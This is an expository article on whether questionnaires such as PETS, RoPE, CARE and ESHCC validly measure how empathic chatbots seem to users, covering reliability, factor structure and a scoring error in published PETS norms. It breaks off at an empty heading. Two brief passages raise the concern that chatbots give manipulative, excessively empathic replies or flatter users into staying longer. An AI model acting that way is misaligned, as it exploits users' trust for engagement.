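# Validity of user perception scales for judging AI social and emotional behavior

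## What perception scales measure and what makes a score valid

A perception scale is a questionnaire in which a person rates how a system seemed or how it made them feel. Researchers and companies use these scales to judge the social and emotional behavior of chatbots, for instance by asking whether people find a chatbot warm or feel understood by it. Many of the scales are older than the chatbots and were written for patients rating doctors or clients rating therapists. The attribute a scale is supposed to measure is its construct. In most of the examples below, the construct is perceived empathy, or how far a person judges that a system understood, shared or cared about their feelings, whatever happens inside the system.

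The definition includes the user's judgment for a practical reason. Most questionnaires about human empathy ask people whether they agree with statements about their own habits. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), who present a collection of chatbot conversations rated by the users themselves in *SENSE-7*, point out that such questions can't meaningfully be put to an AI system. They rely instead on the system's inputs and outputs, which a user can observe.

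### From a conversation to a score

Suppose that Ruth, a nursing student, writes to a chatbot that she has failed the same exam twice and has told nobody at home. The chatbot replies that keeping a disappointment secret can be lonely, and asks which relative she would find easiest to tell. After a few more messages, she gets a form with six statements to rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Ruth's answers are invented, but the statements come from *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), whose participants rated short replies by people and by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

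| Statement | What it is about | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The response was empathetic | the reply | 6 |
| The response was compassionate | the reply | 6 |
| The response was caring | the reply | 7 |
| Reading this response makes me feel comforted | Ruth | 5 |
| Reading this response makes me feel cared for | Ruth | 4 |
| Reading this response makes me feel validated | Ruth | 6 |

The simplest score is the mean of all six answers, 34 divided by 6, or about 5.7. In all but their first study, Wenger and colleagues scored the statements about the reply separately from the statements about the reader, calling the first score empathy and the second feeling heard. Ruth gets 6.3 on empathy and 5.0 on feeling heard. She thinks well of the text but is less sure that it did much for her, and the overall mean doesn't show this difference. A company would then average the scores of thousands of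 users and present the result.

### Three claims from one number

People are tempted to draw at least three conclusions from a perception score: that users felt understood, that the chatbot behaved empathically, and that users benefited. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, but people move from one to another without noticing.

The most modest claim is that Ruth felt understood, and her own report is the natural evidence for it. No outside observer has better access to how she felt, but her report can still mislead. She may have read "validated" differently than the researchers intended, been polite about what she took to be their project, or liked the chatbot so much that she rated it highly on everything. Supporting the claim therefore means ruling out such distortions.

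The claim that the chatbot behaved empathically is about the conversation, so researchers need the transcript and a written description of empathic behavior that trained observers can apply without knowing Ruth's ratings. Ruth's score is at best indirect evidence, because scores can change while the behavior stays the same. Wenger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every participant received an AI-generated reply and only the label varied. People rated the replies with a human label as more empathetic. The same system produced the replies under both labels, so the difference must have come from the readers' beliefs.

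Whether the chatbot benefited Ruth depends on what happened afterwards, such as whether she slept better, told her family or sat the exam again, and on whether she would have done so anyway. Establishing this requires measuring the outcome at a later date and comparing it with a group that didn't use the chatbot, preferably a randomly assigned one. A form that Ruth fills in thirty seconds after the last message provides neither the later measurement nor the comparison.

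It also matters who does the rating. In a well-known 2023 study, which Wenger and colleagues summarize, health professionals compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to medical questions on a Reddit forum. They preferred the AI answers in 78.6 percent of 585 cases and judged them more empathetic. Because the raters were bystanders, their judgments show how professionals saw the system's behavior but not how the people who had asked the questions felt or fared.

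### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Papers about chatbots often report using "a validated scale", wording that measurement theorists have objected to for decades. Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of what scores mean, because scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the items. The 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, written by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. It calls the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect.

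Under the Standards, anyone who wants to interpret or use scores in a way that the developer's evidence does not cover has to supply new evidence. A researcher who takes a questionnaire about doctors, replaces "the doctor" with "the chatbot" and cites the original validation study has not yet supplied any.

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) noted that researchers had written at length about how to collect each kind of validity evidence but very little about how to choose among them. He feared that researchers would choose by convenience. He proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision, including every assumption, and then testing the assumptions, especially the doubtful ones. In a restatement of this approach, *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) added that more ambitious claims need more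 support.

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot. Version B scores 0.4 points higher than version A on the six statements, and the company wants to release B because users feel better understood by it. This reasoning assumes that the six statements cover what the company means by feeling understood, and that users interpret them the same way after talking to B as after talking to A. It also assumes that the difference is larger than chance would produce, that the test conversations resemble those real users will have, and that nothing else about B, such as longer replies, explains the difference. If the company then advertises B as good for mental health, it further assumes that B has that benefit, which evidence for the other assumptions doesn't show. Strong evidence for one assumption doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

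*The argument-based approach to validity* (Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for health questionnaires. The researcher defines the concept, the context of use and the intended interpretation of the score, lists the assumptions behind that interpretation, and sets out existing evidence for and against each one. New studies follow where the evidence is weak, and the process repeats as necessary. The paper also gives some history that may explain the phrase "validated scale". Health researchers adopted the 1974 edition of the Standards, which had separate types of validity, and then worked largely apart from later theory. Many of the questionnaires people now use to assess chatbots come from that tradition.

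Critics of this broad definition say that it confuses what a score means with whether using it is a good idea. Some would call a test valid only if differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. This causal question is worth asking even for someone who accepts Messick's definition. If Ruth would have given the same answers had she felt less understood, no argument about how her score is used can show that it measures how understood she felt.

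### What can go wrong, and which evidence would reveal it

Messick divided threats to validity into two kinds. A scale can leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can reflect things outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). He thought both were present in every assessment. The kinds of evidence below help show how serious each threat is. Under the Standards, they all contribute to a single judgment of validity.

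Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the construct. Suh and colleagues reviewed earlier scales and theories and identified seven dimensions of empathic behavior in a chatbot, including whether it follows the user's situation and whether it keeps continuity over a conversation. The six statements on Ruth's form all concern a single response, so a chatbot could get high marks for its first reply even if it forgot by the fifth message which exam she had failed. This is not a defect in a study of single replies, but it is a serious one if the scores are used to support a claim about a month of conversations. A related question is how people arrive at their answers. Wenger and colleagues also used the statement "I feel connected to the responder", and having a few participants think aloud would help show what they took "connected" to mean when the responder was a program.

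Reliability is the consistency of scores when nothing relevant has changed. If Ruth gives a reply a 6 on Monday, then rereads it on Thursday and gives it a 3, her rating was mostly noise. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error, and reliability is the share of variation in observed scores that comes from true differences. A reliability of 0.80 means that a fifth of the variation is error.

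Differences in scores can come from the raters as well as from the texts they rate. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had participants rate relationship advice written by people and by an early-2024 version of GPT-4. On the item about recognizing the other person's emotional state, differences among raters accounted for about 27 percent of the variation and differences among texts for about 22 percent. Some people give higher ratings than others in general. A scale can therefore separate generous raters from strict ones very well but still be poor at measuring the difference between two chatbots, which is usually what a company wants to know.

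Structural evidence comes from the correlations among the items. The usual method, factor analysis, tests whether one underlying attribute or several could explain the answers. Wenger and colleagues expected a single factor in their first study, but that model fitted badly on one standard index, with an error of 0.227 when researchers usually want less than about 0.08. Ratings of "empathetic" and "compassionate", which both describe the reply, were more closely correlated than a single factor could explain. For the next study the team specified two factors in advance, one for the reply and one for the reader's own state, and the error fell to 0.077. This gives some statistical support for Ruth's two scores. The distinction made little difference to the main comparison, since participants rated the AI replies higher by 0.83 points on one score and 0.84 on the other.

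Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. People who rate a chatbot highly on the six statements should also tend to rate it highly on PETS, a ten-item questionnaire about how empathic a technology seems, and describe it in similar terms in an interview. Agreement with the interview is stronger evidence, because people's habits in filling out rating forms affect both questionnaires.

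Discriminant evidence shows that a scale measures its intended construct rather than a different one. If scores for perceived empathy rise and fall exactly with scores for good writing, the empathy scale is measuring good writing. Festor and colleagues used one item each for recognizing the other person's emotions, sharing them and wanting to help. Among the 641 participants in their first experiment, the GPT-4 texts scored higher than the human ones on recognizing emotions (4.08 against 3.56 on a five-point scale) and on wanting to help (4.23 against 3.92). On sharing emotions, the human texts scored slightly higher, but the difference was not reliable. Readers who merely liked the AI texts better should have rated them higher on all three items. One weakness is that the sharing item refers to similar "emotions or situations", so a reader might have agreed with it just because the writer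 mentioned a breakup of their own.

When such a general liking raises ratings on every item, regardless of the item's content, it is called a halo effect. Wenger and colleagues' results may show one. They asked participants how much effort the responder had put into a reply. In their second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 0.80 more points of empathy and 0.91 more of feeling heard, and perceived effort accounted for about half of the variation within a person's ratings. Participants also credited GPT-4o with more effort than the human writers, although it produces text in seconds. The data fit two explanations. Participants may have been rating the overall quality of the reply on every item, or they may have taken visible effort as a sign of care, in which case the correlation is part of how perceived empathy works rather than an error.

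Ceiling effects are easier to spot. Scores bunch at the top of the scale, which then cannot separate good from better. When Festor and colleagues told readers that a human had written the GPT-4 texts, the mean score for wanting to help was 4.32 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.80, so the maximum was less than one standard deviation above the mean. If a newer model had written much better advice, many of those readers could not have given it a higher score.

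Measurement invariance means that a given score has the same meaning in different groups or for different targets. Suppose researchers give the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire about a client's working relationship with a therapist, to clients of therapists and to users of a chatbot, and both groups average 5. The chatbot users may have meant "good, for a machine". To test for invariance, researchers fit the same factor model in both groups and check whether each item tracks the construct equally strongly and whether people at the same level of the construct give the same answer on average. If the second condition fails, the two averages can't be meaningfully compared, however large the samples.

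Criterion evidence ties scores to something outside the questionnaire, such as whether a user comes back or how depressed they are a month later. The main result of Wenger and colleagues shows that such ties can't be taken for granted. Before each reply, their participants could choose whether a human or the AI would supply it, and the reply really came from the source they chose. They rated the AI replies higher but chose the human in 57.1, 57.8 and 62.1 percent of trials in the first three studies, so anyone predicting their choices from their ratings would have predicted the wrong source. Choosing a source is different from rating a reply, and a person may have good reasons for preferring human company that have nothing to do with the quality of the text.

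### The trouble with a high alpha

Studies of chatbots often report one statistic before any other, Cronbach's alpha. It measures internal consistency, how closely the items of a scale correlate with one another. In its standardized form it needs two numbers, the number of items k and their mean correlation r:

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For ten items with a mean correlation of 0.7, alpha is (10 × 0.7) / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 0.96. Researchers commonly accept 0.70 or higher, so this looks excellent.

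The formula for alpha does not take into account what the items mean. Alpha also rises as items are added, provided the average correlation between them stays the same. Ten items that correlate at only 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81, and twenty such items have an alpha of 0.90. Alpha can be high even when the items measure two unrelated attributes. Suppose a scale has five items on whether the chatbot understood the user's feelings and five on whether it ran quickly, with correlations of 0.8 within each set and zero between the sets. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 correlate at 0.8 and 25 do not correlate, so the mean correlation is 0.36. Alpha is then 0.85, although the total score does not measure any single attribute.

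Near-synonyms also raise alpha. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, examined three questionnaire items about wanting to outdo other students. Their alpha was 0.899, but it fell to 0.793 after Alkhadim removed the part of their correlation estimated to come from overlapping wording. The sample was only 37 students and the correction is Alkhadim's own proposal, so the exact figure matters less than the direction. "Empathetic", "compassionate" and "caring" are surely at least as close in meaning as those three items. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, treat a value above 0.90 as a possible sign of redundant items. They also note that alpha belongs to the scores of a particular sample, so a value from hospital patients can't be assumed to hold for the users of an app.

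The most extreme demonstration uses meaningless items. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, a 2020 paper, researchers gave 610 people eight statements about intelligence in which the made-up word "gavagai" replaced "intelligence". Earlier experiments had found that answers to such nonsense show high internal consistency and a tidy factor structure, and the researchers wanted to know why. One plausible explanation is that each person settles on a meaning for the word and sticks to it. The researchers do not conclude that factor analysis is useless, and that seems right, because the answers really are consistent. The statistics measure that consistency correctly, but they can't show what the answers mean. A chatbot user who is unsure what it would mean for software to "care" may likewise pick a private interpretation and apply it to all ten items.

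Alpha is popular because researchers can compute it from the answers they already have, whereas nearly everything else in this section requires another group of people, another measure or more time.

### Is it enough that the user feels understood?

People disagree about what anyone should want from a chatbot, and this disagreement underlies the technical questions. Wenger and colleagues set out both sides.

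On one view, a response to someone in distress should be judged by the recipient's experience, meaning whether it meets their need to feel comforted, cared for, and validated. Human empathy often fails that test. People tire of it or avoid it because it is demanding, and, as Festor and colleagues add, they extend it more readily to those they love than to strangers. A chatbot is available at any hour, and its hundredth reply is as patient as its first. Supporters of this view can also point out that recipients cannot directly observe a human comforter's feelings either, and rely on words and behavior. The comfort does not seem to depend on deception, since participants in the study by Wenger and colleagues knew whether a person or GPT-4o had written each reply and still reported feeling more heard by GPT-4o.

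The opposing view starts from the definition of empathy, which psychologists usually take to include sharing another person's experience, understanding their perspective, and feeling a concern that moves one to relieve their suffering. A system with no emotional experience cannot share another's experience or feel concern, so its expressions of sympathy are fake and, according to some critics, deceptive. The argument is strongest when applied to feeling cared for, which is partly a belief that somebody minds what happens to you. If nobody does, the comfort rests on a mistake, even if it is pleasant. Ordinary people appear to find this argument persuasive, since they rate AI text lower when it is labeled as AI, and many choose a human reply that they end up liking less. A truthful label does not fully resolve the objection, because a user can know that the other party is a program and still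 slip into feeling that it cares.

Much of this dispute does not affect the claim that users felt understood. Both sides can agree that Ruth felt comforted, but they disagree about the value of that comfort. The objection weakens the claim that the chatbot behaved empathically. Someone who accepts the objection has to use a weaker description, such as "the replies acknowledged the user's feelings and asked about them", which observers can check in a transcript and which attributes no feeling to the system. No score from a user questionnaire can confirm or refute the premise that chatbots have no experience.

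Both sides need evidence, beyond their own principles, to show whether comfort from a chatbot benefits people. The recipient-centered view makes it plausible that comfort does people good, but someone can feel relief that evening and still be harmed later. Festor and colleagues mention the worry that companies design AI tools to keep people engaged, which leads the tools to give excessively empathic, even manipulative, replies. Ruth might feel better every night and put off telling her family for another month. The critics would need to show that comfort from a chatbot does less good, or wears off, once a person reflects on where it came from. If they say instead that being deceived is bad for someone regardless of how they feel or what follows, they mean something by "benefit" that a follow-up study of sleep or depression would not measure. A researcher who agrees with them has to say so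 before choosing an outcome.

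## Choosing a scale for perceived empathy

Suppose the company with two versions of its chatbot wants to claim only that users feel better understood by version B. It needs a questionnaire, and many have "empathy" in the title. But some measure the rater's own empathy, others are meant for outside observers, and researchers have tested very few with software.

### What is on offer

The quickest option is a single question. *Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems* (Concannon and Tomalin, 2023) describes a 2022 evaluation in which annotators scored a system's replies from 1 to 5 for empathy, based on whether the speaker understood the feelings of others and fully showed it. An annotator who believes that software can't understand anything might give every reply a 1, while another might judge only the wording, and nobody could tell from the scores which standard each had used. A single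 question also leaves no way to check internal consistency. It is still a sensible choice when people have to rate dozens of short replies, since few would answer ten items carefully for each one.

Many researchers instead reword a questionnaire about human empathy. The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, for example, has 16 items on which people describe their own empathy. One research team turned it into a rating of a virtual character but, as Concannon and Tomalin note, did not publish the new wording, so nobody can check or reuse it. *Empatía Percibida en Interacciones Humano-Agente* (Hitos-García, Gutiérrez-Vela and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison of instruments a virtual reality study that used the original version. That study was about how much empathy people felt for a virtual character, so such scores don't measure how empathic a chatbot seems to its users.

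The Consultation and Relational Empathy measure (CARE) is closer to what the company needs, because patients use it to rate a doctor. But one item concerns whether the doctor really listened, without looking at notes or the computer, and a chatbot has no notes to look at. Once the company drops or rewrites such items, it needs new evidence of validity, as with any adapted scale.

Charrier and colleagues designed the Robot's Perceived Empathy scale (RoPE, 2019) for machines and avoided wording that presupposes abilities robots lack. It has 18 items on empathic understanding and empathic response, plus four others. According to Hitos-García and colleagues, experts in cognitive science and robotics carried out a preliminary validation, and the developers planned an experiment with a small robot. In 2020, other researchers used RoPE with a medical chatbot. The scores changed with the chatbot's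 style of reply, which is encouraging, but the researchers called for larger samples and other settings. Some wording fits robots better than text. A later questionnaire based on RoPE asks whether the agent's appearance or audio is pleasant, and Concannon and Tomalin point out that a typed conversation has neither in any useful sense.

Concannon and Tomalin proposed the Empathy Scale for Human-Computer Communication (ESHCC) for observers who read the transcript of a whole conversation. They took the nine items of the Therapist Empathy Scale, removed references to tone of voice and other nonverbal signals, and added a tenth item on avoiding "credibility fallacies". A chatbot commits one when it claims an experience it obviously can't have had, for instance that chamomile tea helps it sleep. The practical argument for using observers is that a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice,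 so only one user ever has a particular conversation. Any number of observers can read it, and a researcher can check whether they agree.

Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, prefer the user as the rater. They cite psychotherapy research suggesting that clients' ratings of empathy perform better than observers' ratings, and they doubt that an observer can capture what a user perceived. The two kinds of rating conflict less than they seem to, because observers are best placed to judge what the chatbot did in a conversation and users how it came across.

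| Option | Origin | Items | Who rates | Evidence with AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | Written for one study | 1 | User or observer | Usually none |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, reworded | People describing their own empathy | 16 | User or observer | New evidence needed for each rewording |
| CARE, reworded | Patients rating a doctor | 10 | User | New evidence needed for each rewording |
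| RoPE (2019) | Human empathy measures, adapted for robots | 18, plus 4 extra | User | Preliminary expert review, some use with a chatbot |
| ESHCC (2023) | Therapist Empathy Scale | 10 | Observer | None in the article that introduced it |
| PETS (2024) | Interviews with experts | 10 | User | Factor analyses, retest and comparison with related scales, all with scripted scenarios |

The ESHCC entry contradicts Hitos-García and colleagues, who say the scale has high reliability and a confirmed factor structure. In the original article, Concannon and Tomalin report no such data and write that the scale first needs a rigorous validation study. Hitos-García and colleagues' comparison also lists five items for each PETS subscale, but one has six and the other has four. Anyone choosing a scale should read the original article, even if a good review is available.

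### How PETS went from 100 statements to ten

Users answer the ten PETS items on sliders from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 100 ("strongly agree"). Six items form the Emotional Responsiveness subscale (ER) and cover whether the system considered the user's mental state, seemed emotionally intelligent, expressed emotions, sympathized, showed interest and helped the user cope with an emotional situation. The other four form the Understanding and Trust subscale (UT) and cover whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and whether the user trusted it.

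The developers suspected that people think of empathy differently when it comes from a machine, so they began by interviewing 18 experts, mostly from human-computer interaction and psychology. They condensed the transcripts into 100 statements, and eight other experts judged how relevant each one was. The developers kept the 45 statements that at least five of the eight found relevant. This cutoff was lenient, since the guideline they cite for excellent content validity works out to seven of eight experts, and only 13 statements met it. A focus group of six people then removed nine of the 45 statements and added two reworded ones, which left 38.

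In the next round, 324 people each read or listened to one of 18 scripted scenarios and imagined being the user. The scenarios came in pairs. In one pair, the empathic system is a robot that comforts a nervous patient in a doctor's waiting room, and the functional one is a digital kiosk that gives health information and takes down the patient's data. Averaged over the 38 statements, the empathic systems scored 67.4 and the functional ones 33.9. The developers then removed statements that had skewed answers, correlated weakly with the rest or nearly duplicated another statement. An exploratory factor analysis suggested two factors, and the developers kept the twelve statements with a loading of at least 0.75 on one of them (a loading is roughly the correlation between a statement and its factor).

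For the confirmatory analysis, the developers made four animated videos of about two minutes each. One showed an empathic robot that helps the user play a board game, and another showed an empathic voice assistant in an office. The other two showed a plain board game app and office software that sends notifications. Each of 200 new participants watched one video. The model with twelve items had an error of 0.084 on the same index that Wenger and colleagues used, slightly above the usual limit of 0.08. Removing two more items reduced the error to 0.052. Trimming a scale nearly always improves the fit in the data that guided the trimming, so the developers tested the ten remaining items on another 100 people and got an error of 0.034.

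Alpha in this last sample was 0.96 for the whole scale, 0.96 for ER and 0.87 for UT. Twelve weeks later, 51 of the 100 people took part again. The correlation between their earlier and later scores was 0.89 for the whole scale, 0.92 for ER and 0.67 for UT.

Another 96 people filled in PETS along with questionnaires about related attributes. PETS correlated at 0.39 to 0.53 with three measures of mutual understanding and emotional connection, as expected if it measures something like perceived empathy. Its correlations with usability and trust in automation were weak, between about −0.1 and 0.3.

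### The overlap with human-likeness

In this last study, PETS was less clearly distinct from the five anthropomorphism items in the Godspeed questionnaires, which researchers often use for robots. Schmidmaier and colleagues computed a confidence interval for the correlation between each PETS subscale and the other scales, and took an upper limit above 0.75 as a warning that two scales might not be distinct. For Godspeed anthropomorphism, the upper limits were 0.858 with ER and 0.848 with UT. They called this "a marginal problem" and ran a further factor analysis, in which the correlations were only 0.347 and 0.330. They concluded that the two constructs are mostly independent.

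These results are hard to reconcile. In a sample of 96, an ordinary correlation of 0.35 has an upper 95 percent limit of about 0.51. An upper limit of 0.86 would normally go with a correlation of nearly 0.8. Correlations between factors have somewhat different intervals, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Until someone reanalyzes the data, it is safer to assume that the two scales may overlap a great deal.

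The videos would make such an overlap likely because the empathic systems were a robot that talked and blushed and an assistant with a human-sounding voice, while the functional systems were apps. Viewers who rated the robot as both more human-like and more empathic than the app were probably right about both. We can't tell from such data whether people would still find a system empathic if it didn't resemble a person. Testing that requires an experiment that varies one attribute without the other.

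### Why the reliability figures flatter the scale

The participants in all these studies read about a system, listened to a scenario or watched a video, but never used the system they rated. An item such as "The system understood my needs" was therefore odd, because the needs belonged to a character in an animation. The developers blurred the character and kept it gender-neutral so that viewers could put themselves in its place, but a viewer who imagines being comforted has no real problem that the system could misunderstand. The developers acknowledge the lack of interaction as a limitation, which they accepted so that they could fully control what each system did.

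Combining ratings of very different systems can also inflate alpha. Suppose six items correlate at 0.4 among people who have all watched the same kind of system. By the formula given earlier, their alpha is 0.80. If a study combines viewers of a sympathetic robot with viewers of a notification app, and the kind of system accounts for 60 percent of the variation in each item, the average correlation becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 and alpha rises to 0.95. The items are the same and people answer them no more carefully than before. The items correlate more strongly only because viewers rate the two systems so differently.

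Differences between the kinds of system raise retest correlations as well as loadings. In the sample of 100, the published test statistics imply that the kind of system accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in ER scores and 24 percent in UT scores. If people saw the same kind of video both times, ER would have had a retest correlation of around 0.64 even if the viewers of each kind had answered with no individual consistency. Removing this effect lowers the ER correlation from the observed 0.92 to roughly 0.78 among viewers of the same kind of system, and the UT correlation from 0.67 to about 0.57. These figures are rough, but 0.78 is still respectable and 0.57 is rather low.

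The company's two versions are both fluent chatbots, so it needs a scale that can detect a much smaller difference than the ones in the validation study. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report results for 200 English speakers who watched versions of the four videos. The median total was 80.6 for the empathic robot and 69.7 for the empathic office assistant, but with 50 viewers each, the difference was not statistically reliable. The two systems may really have been about equally empathic. Either way, the company should calculate alpha and the factor structure separately for the users of each version.

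The scripts also varied several behaviors at once. Schmidmaier and colleagues wrote the empathic systems to show understanding, express emotions and offer support, and the functional systems to do none of these. Items about the three behaviors were therefore bound to correlate. They might not correlate for a chatbot that offers a great deal of support but never mentions a feeling, and ER would then no longer behave like a single attribute.

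### Trust, expressed emotions and what the scale leaves out

The PETS item "I trusted the system" is unusual for an empathy scale, because people can trust a calculator without finding it empathic and can be wary of a system because it understands them well. Some participants in the PETS studies raised concerns about privacy and surveillance by systems that detect emotions. In the final model, the trust item had a loading of 0.60, so the factor accounted for about 36 percent of its variation (0.60 squared), compared with 88 percent for the item on understanding needs. The trust item causes problems when a researcher wants to show that empathic chatbots earn more trust. Part of the correlation between PETS and a trust questionnaire will come from this item, so the researcher should recalculate the correlation without it.

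The item "The system expressed emotions" is more contentious. A chatbot that writes "That makes me sad" should gain points on it. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which brief displayed reflections of this kind increased perceived empathy. An observer using ESHCC might mark the same sentence down as a credibility fallacy. Users don't necessarily want such talk either. In a 2019 survey that Hitos-García and colleagues summarize, people rated a system's help and interest more favorably than its expressions of its own feelings. A chatbot that follows Ruth's situation closely but never claims an emotion could lose up to 10 points of its PETS total on this item alone.

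The item is defensible as a measure of perceived empathy, because many people will see a system that seems to respond emotionally as more empathic. But a company should decide whether it wants its chatbot to talk about feelings before it treats a higher PETS score as a design goal.

The first list of 100 statements also included statements that the system was patronizing, that it was judgmental and that it tried to manipulate the user. All three were dropped when experts judged relevance, and the final scale has no negatively worded items. Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge that positive wording alone may raise scores and that PETS treats empathy as purely good. If version B flatters its users into staying longer, its PETS scores may rise, and the company couldn't detect the flattery from the ten items.

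### Scoring PETS, and a problem in the published values

The developers give this formula for the total score:

PETS = 0.6·ER + 0.4·UT

ER is the mean of its six items and UT is the mean of its four, so the weights give every item equal influence on the total. The total therefore equals the mean of all ten sliders, which makes it easy to check.

Schmidmaier and colleagues suggest that other researchers compare their results with the mean scores of the four videos, but the published totals do not match the formula. For the empathic robot, ER is 76.2 and UT is 49.7, so the total should be 0.6 × 76.2 + 0.4 × 49.7 = 65.6. The published total is 75.5. The other three totals are also too high.

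| Video | ER | UT as published | Total from the formula | Published total | Total with UT × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic robot | 76.2 | 49.7 | 65.6 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Game app | 17.7 | 37.3 | 25.5 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Empathic office assistant | 61.4 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Office software | 11.2 | 15.9 | 13.1 | 16.3 | 16.3 |

Multiplying UT by 1.5 makes all four totals correct, apart from rounding. Most likely, someone summed the four UT items and divided by six, the number of items in the other subscale. If so, the correct UT means would be about 75, 56, 60 and 24.

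Newer data support this reading. The 200 English speakers in the 2026 paper gave the same four systems median UT scores of 77.5, 58.8, 71.5 and 23.3. These figures are much closer to the corrected values than to the published ones, although they are medians rather than means and come from different participants.

The published UT values should therefore not be used as norms. If version B had a UT score of 60, it would be clearly below the empathic robot's corrected score of about 75, but the published score of 49.7 would lead the company to conclude that users found version B more understanding and trustworthy than the robot. The published totals and ER scores seem to be sound, but they come from 100 people, split across four videos, who were reacting to scripted animations. The company would learn more by testing its own earlier version alongside the new one.

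### PETS after real conversations and in other languages

Researchers have since used PETS with systems that respond to the participant. In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), people filled it in after interacting with a robot. Some of these studies, such as the five-participant evaluation in *Empathic Prompting* (2025), are too small to provide evidence about the scale itself.

The experiment by Cox and colleagues is more informative. They had 234 people describe two personal problems to a GPT-4o chatbot, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings. Before the advice appeared, one group saw five seconds of displayed "thinking" about being supportive and non-judgmental, another saw "thinking" about expert knowledge, and a third saw none. All three groups got advice generated with the same prompt.

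| Displayed "thinking" | ER | UT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 49.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| Expertise | 39.2 | 71.6 | 52.2 |
| None | 35.2 | 61.7 | 45.8 |

These totals follow the formula. Compared with no display, the emotional display reliably raised ER and the expertise display reliably raised UT, but only the emotional display reliably raised the total. On their own, the totals of 55.6 and 52.2 make the two displays look nearly equal, although people responded to them quite differently. This is a good argument for always reporting both subscales. It also shows that the subscales can change separately in real use, which the pooled videos could not establish as well.

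ER also depended on the topic. With the same chatbot, it averaged 45.4 when people wrote about feelings and 36.9 when they wrote about habits. Someone who only asked how to get to bed on time would find it hard to agree that the system helped them cope with an emotional situation. If version A's testers bring lighter problems than version B's, the scores will reflect the problems as well as the chatbots, so the company should assign the topics or randomize who talks to which version.

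The other validation work since 2024 concerns translations. A German version appeared in 2025 and a Chinese one, by Schmidmaier and colleagues, in 2026. For the Chinese version, 200 people in mainland China watched the four videos with Mandarin soundtracks. Tests of measurement invariance supported comparable loadings and intercepts in Chinese and English (an item's intercept is the answer expected at a fixed level of the construct). The subscales were harder to separate in Chinese, where the factors correlated at 0.94, than in English, where they correlated at 0.85, so Chinese users may be giving something close to one overall impression.

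Even when a scale passes an invariance test, its scores may not be comparable across languages. Chinese and English speakers rated the empathic systems about the same, but the median total for the office software was 58.3 in Chinese and 14.1 in English. The researchers offer three possible explanations: Chinese respondents may avoid the bottom of a scale more than others do, the two groups came from different survey panels, or people in the two cultures may interpret an absence of empathy differently. The first would affect all ten items in much the same way, so an invariance test could easily miss it. A company that launches in both markets therefore can't conclude from these scores alone that its plainest product seems warmer in China.

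Neither the Chinese study nor the English sample it used involved a live conversation, and the Chinese study did not compare PETS with any other measure. It is also still unclear whether PETS scores relate to anything outside a questionnaire. In 2024 the developers left such criterion evidence to future work and suggested studying whether people share more with an empathic system or keep using it.

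### Which scale for which purpose

PETS is currently the best-supported scale for comparing how empathic chatbots seem to their users, provided that people fill it in after a real conversation and the researcher reports ER and UT separately. It is less suited to claims about the user's own state, because nine of its ten items describe the system and the tenth is about trust. The list of 38 items included one about whether the system made the user feel comfortable, but it was dropped after the factor analysis. If the company wants to say that users felt comforted or cared for, the statements about the reader that Wenger and colleagues used are closer to that claim, though they too need testing after longer conversations.

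A study that compares a chatbot with doctors needs a questionnaire that applies to both. CARE is a reasonable starting point because patients already use it to rate doctors, but the researcher should remove items that only apply to someone physically present, use the same wording for both groups, and test for invariance. For embodied robots, RoPE is useful mainly when a researcher wants to compare results with earlier RoPE studies. Older adults may need a shorter or simpler questionnaire, and Hitos-García and colleagues have proposed a new one, CEPRS, for them. The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire is best used unchanged, to test whether empathic people rate chatbots differently.

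When the claim is about what the chatbot did, ESHCC gives observers a more detailed guide than a single question does. At least two observers should rate each transcript independently, and the researcher should report how well they agreed, since the scale has no track record. SENSE-7, a collection by Suh and colleagues, is an alternative for researchers who want users to judge specific behaviors in their own conversations. For customer service, Hitos-García and colleagues describe a 2024 framework in which people annotated 2,000 dialogues for engagement, understanding, sympathy and helpfulness. Those ratings were related to satisfaction with the conversation, but a customer with a late parcel wants something different from a sympathetic reply than a student like Ruth does.

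## Applying therapeutic-alliance questionnaires to chatbots

Some companies claim that people bond with a chatbot much as they would with a therapist, which goes further than claiming that users feel understood. To support this, researchers usually take a questionnaire about the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between client and therapist, and replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name. This changes what several of the questions mean.

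### Bond, tasks and goals

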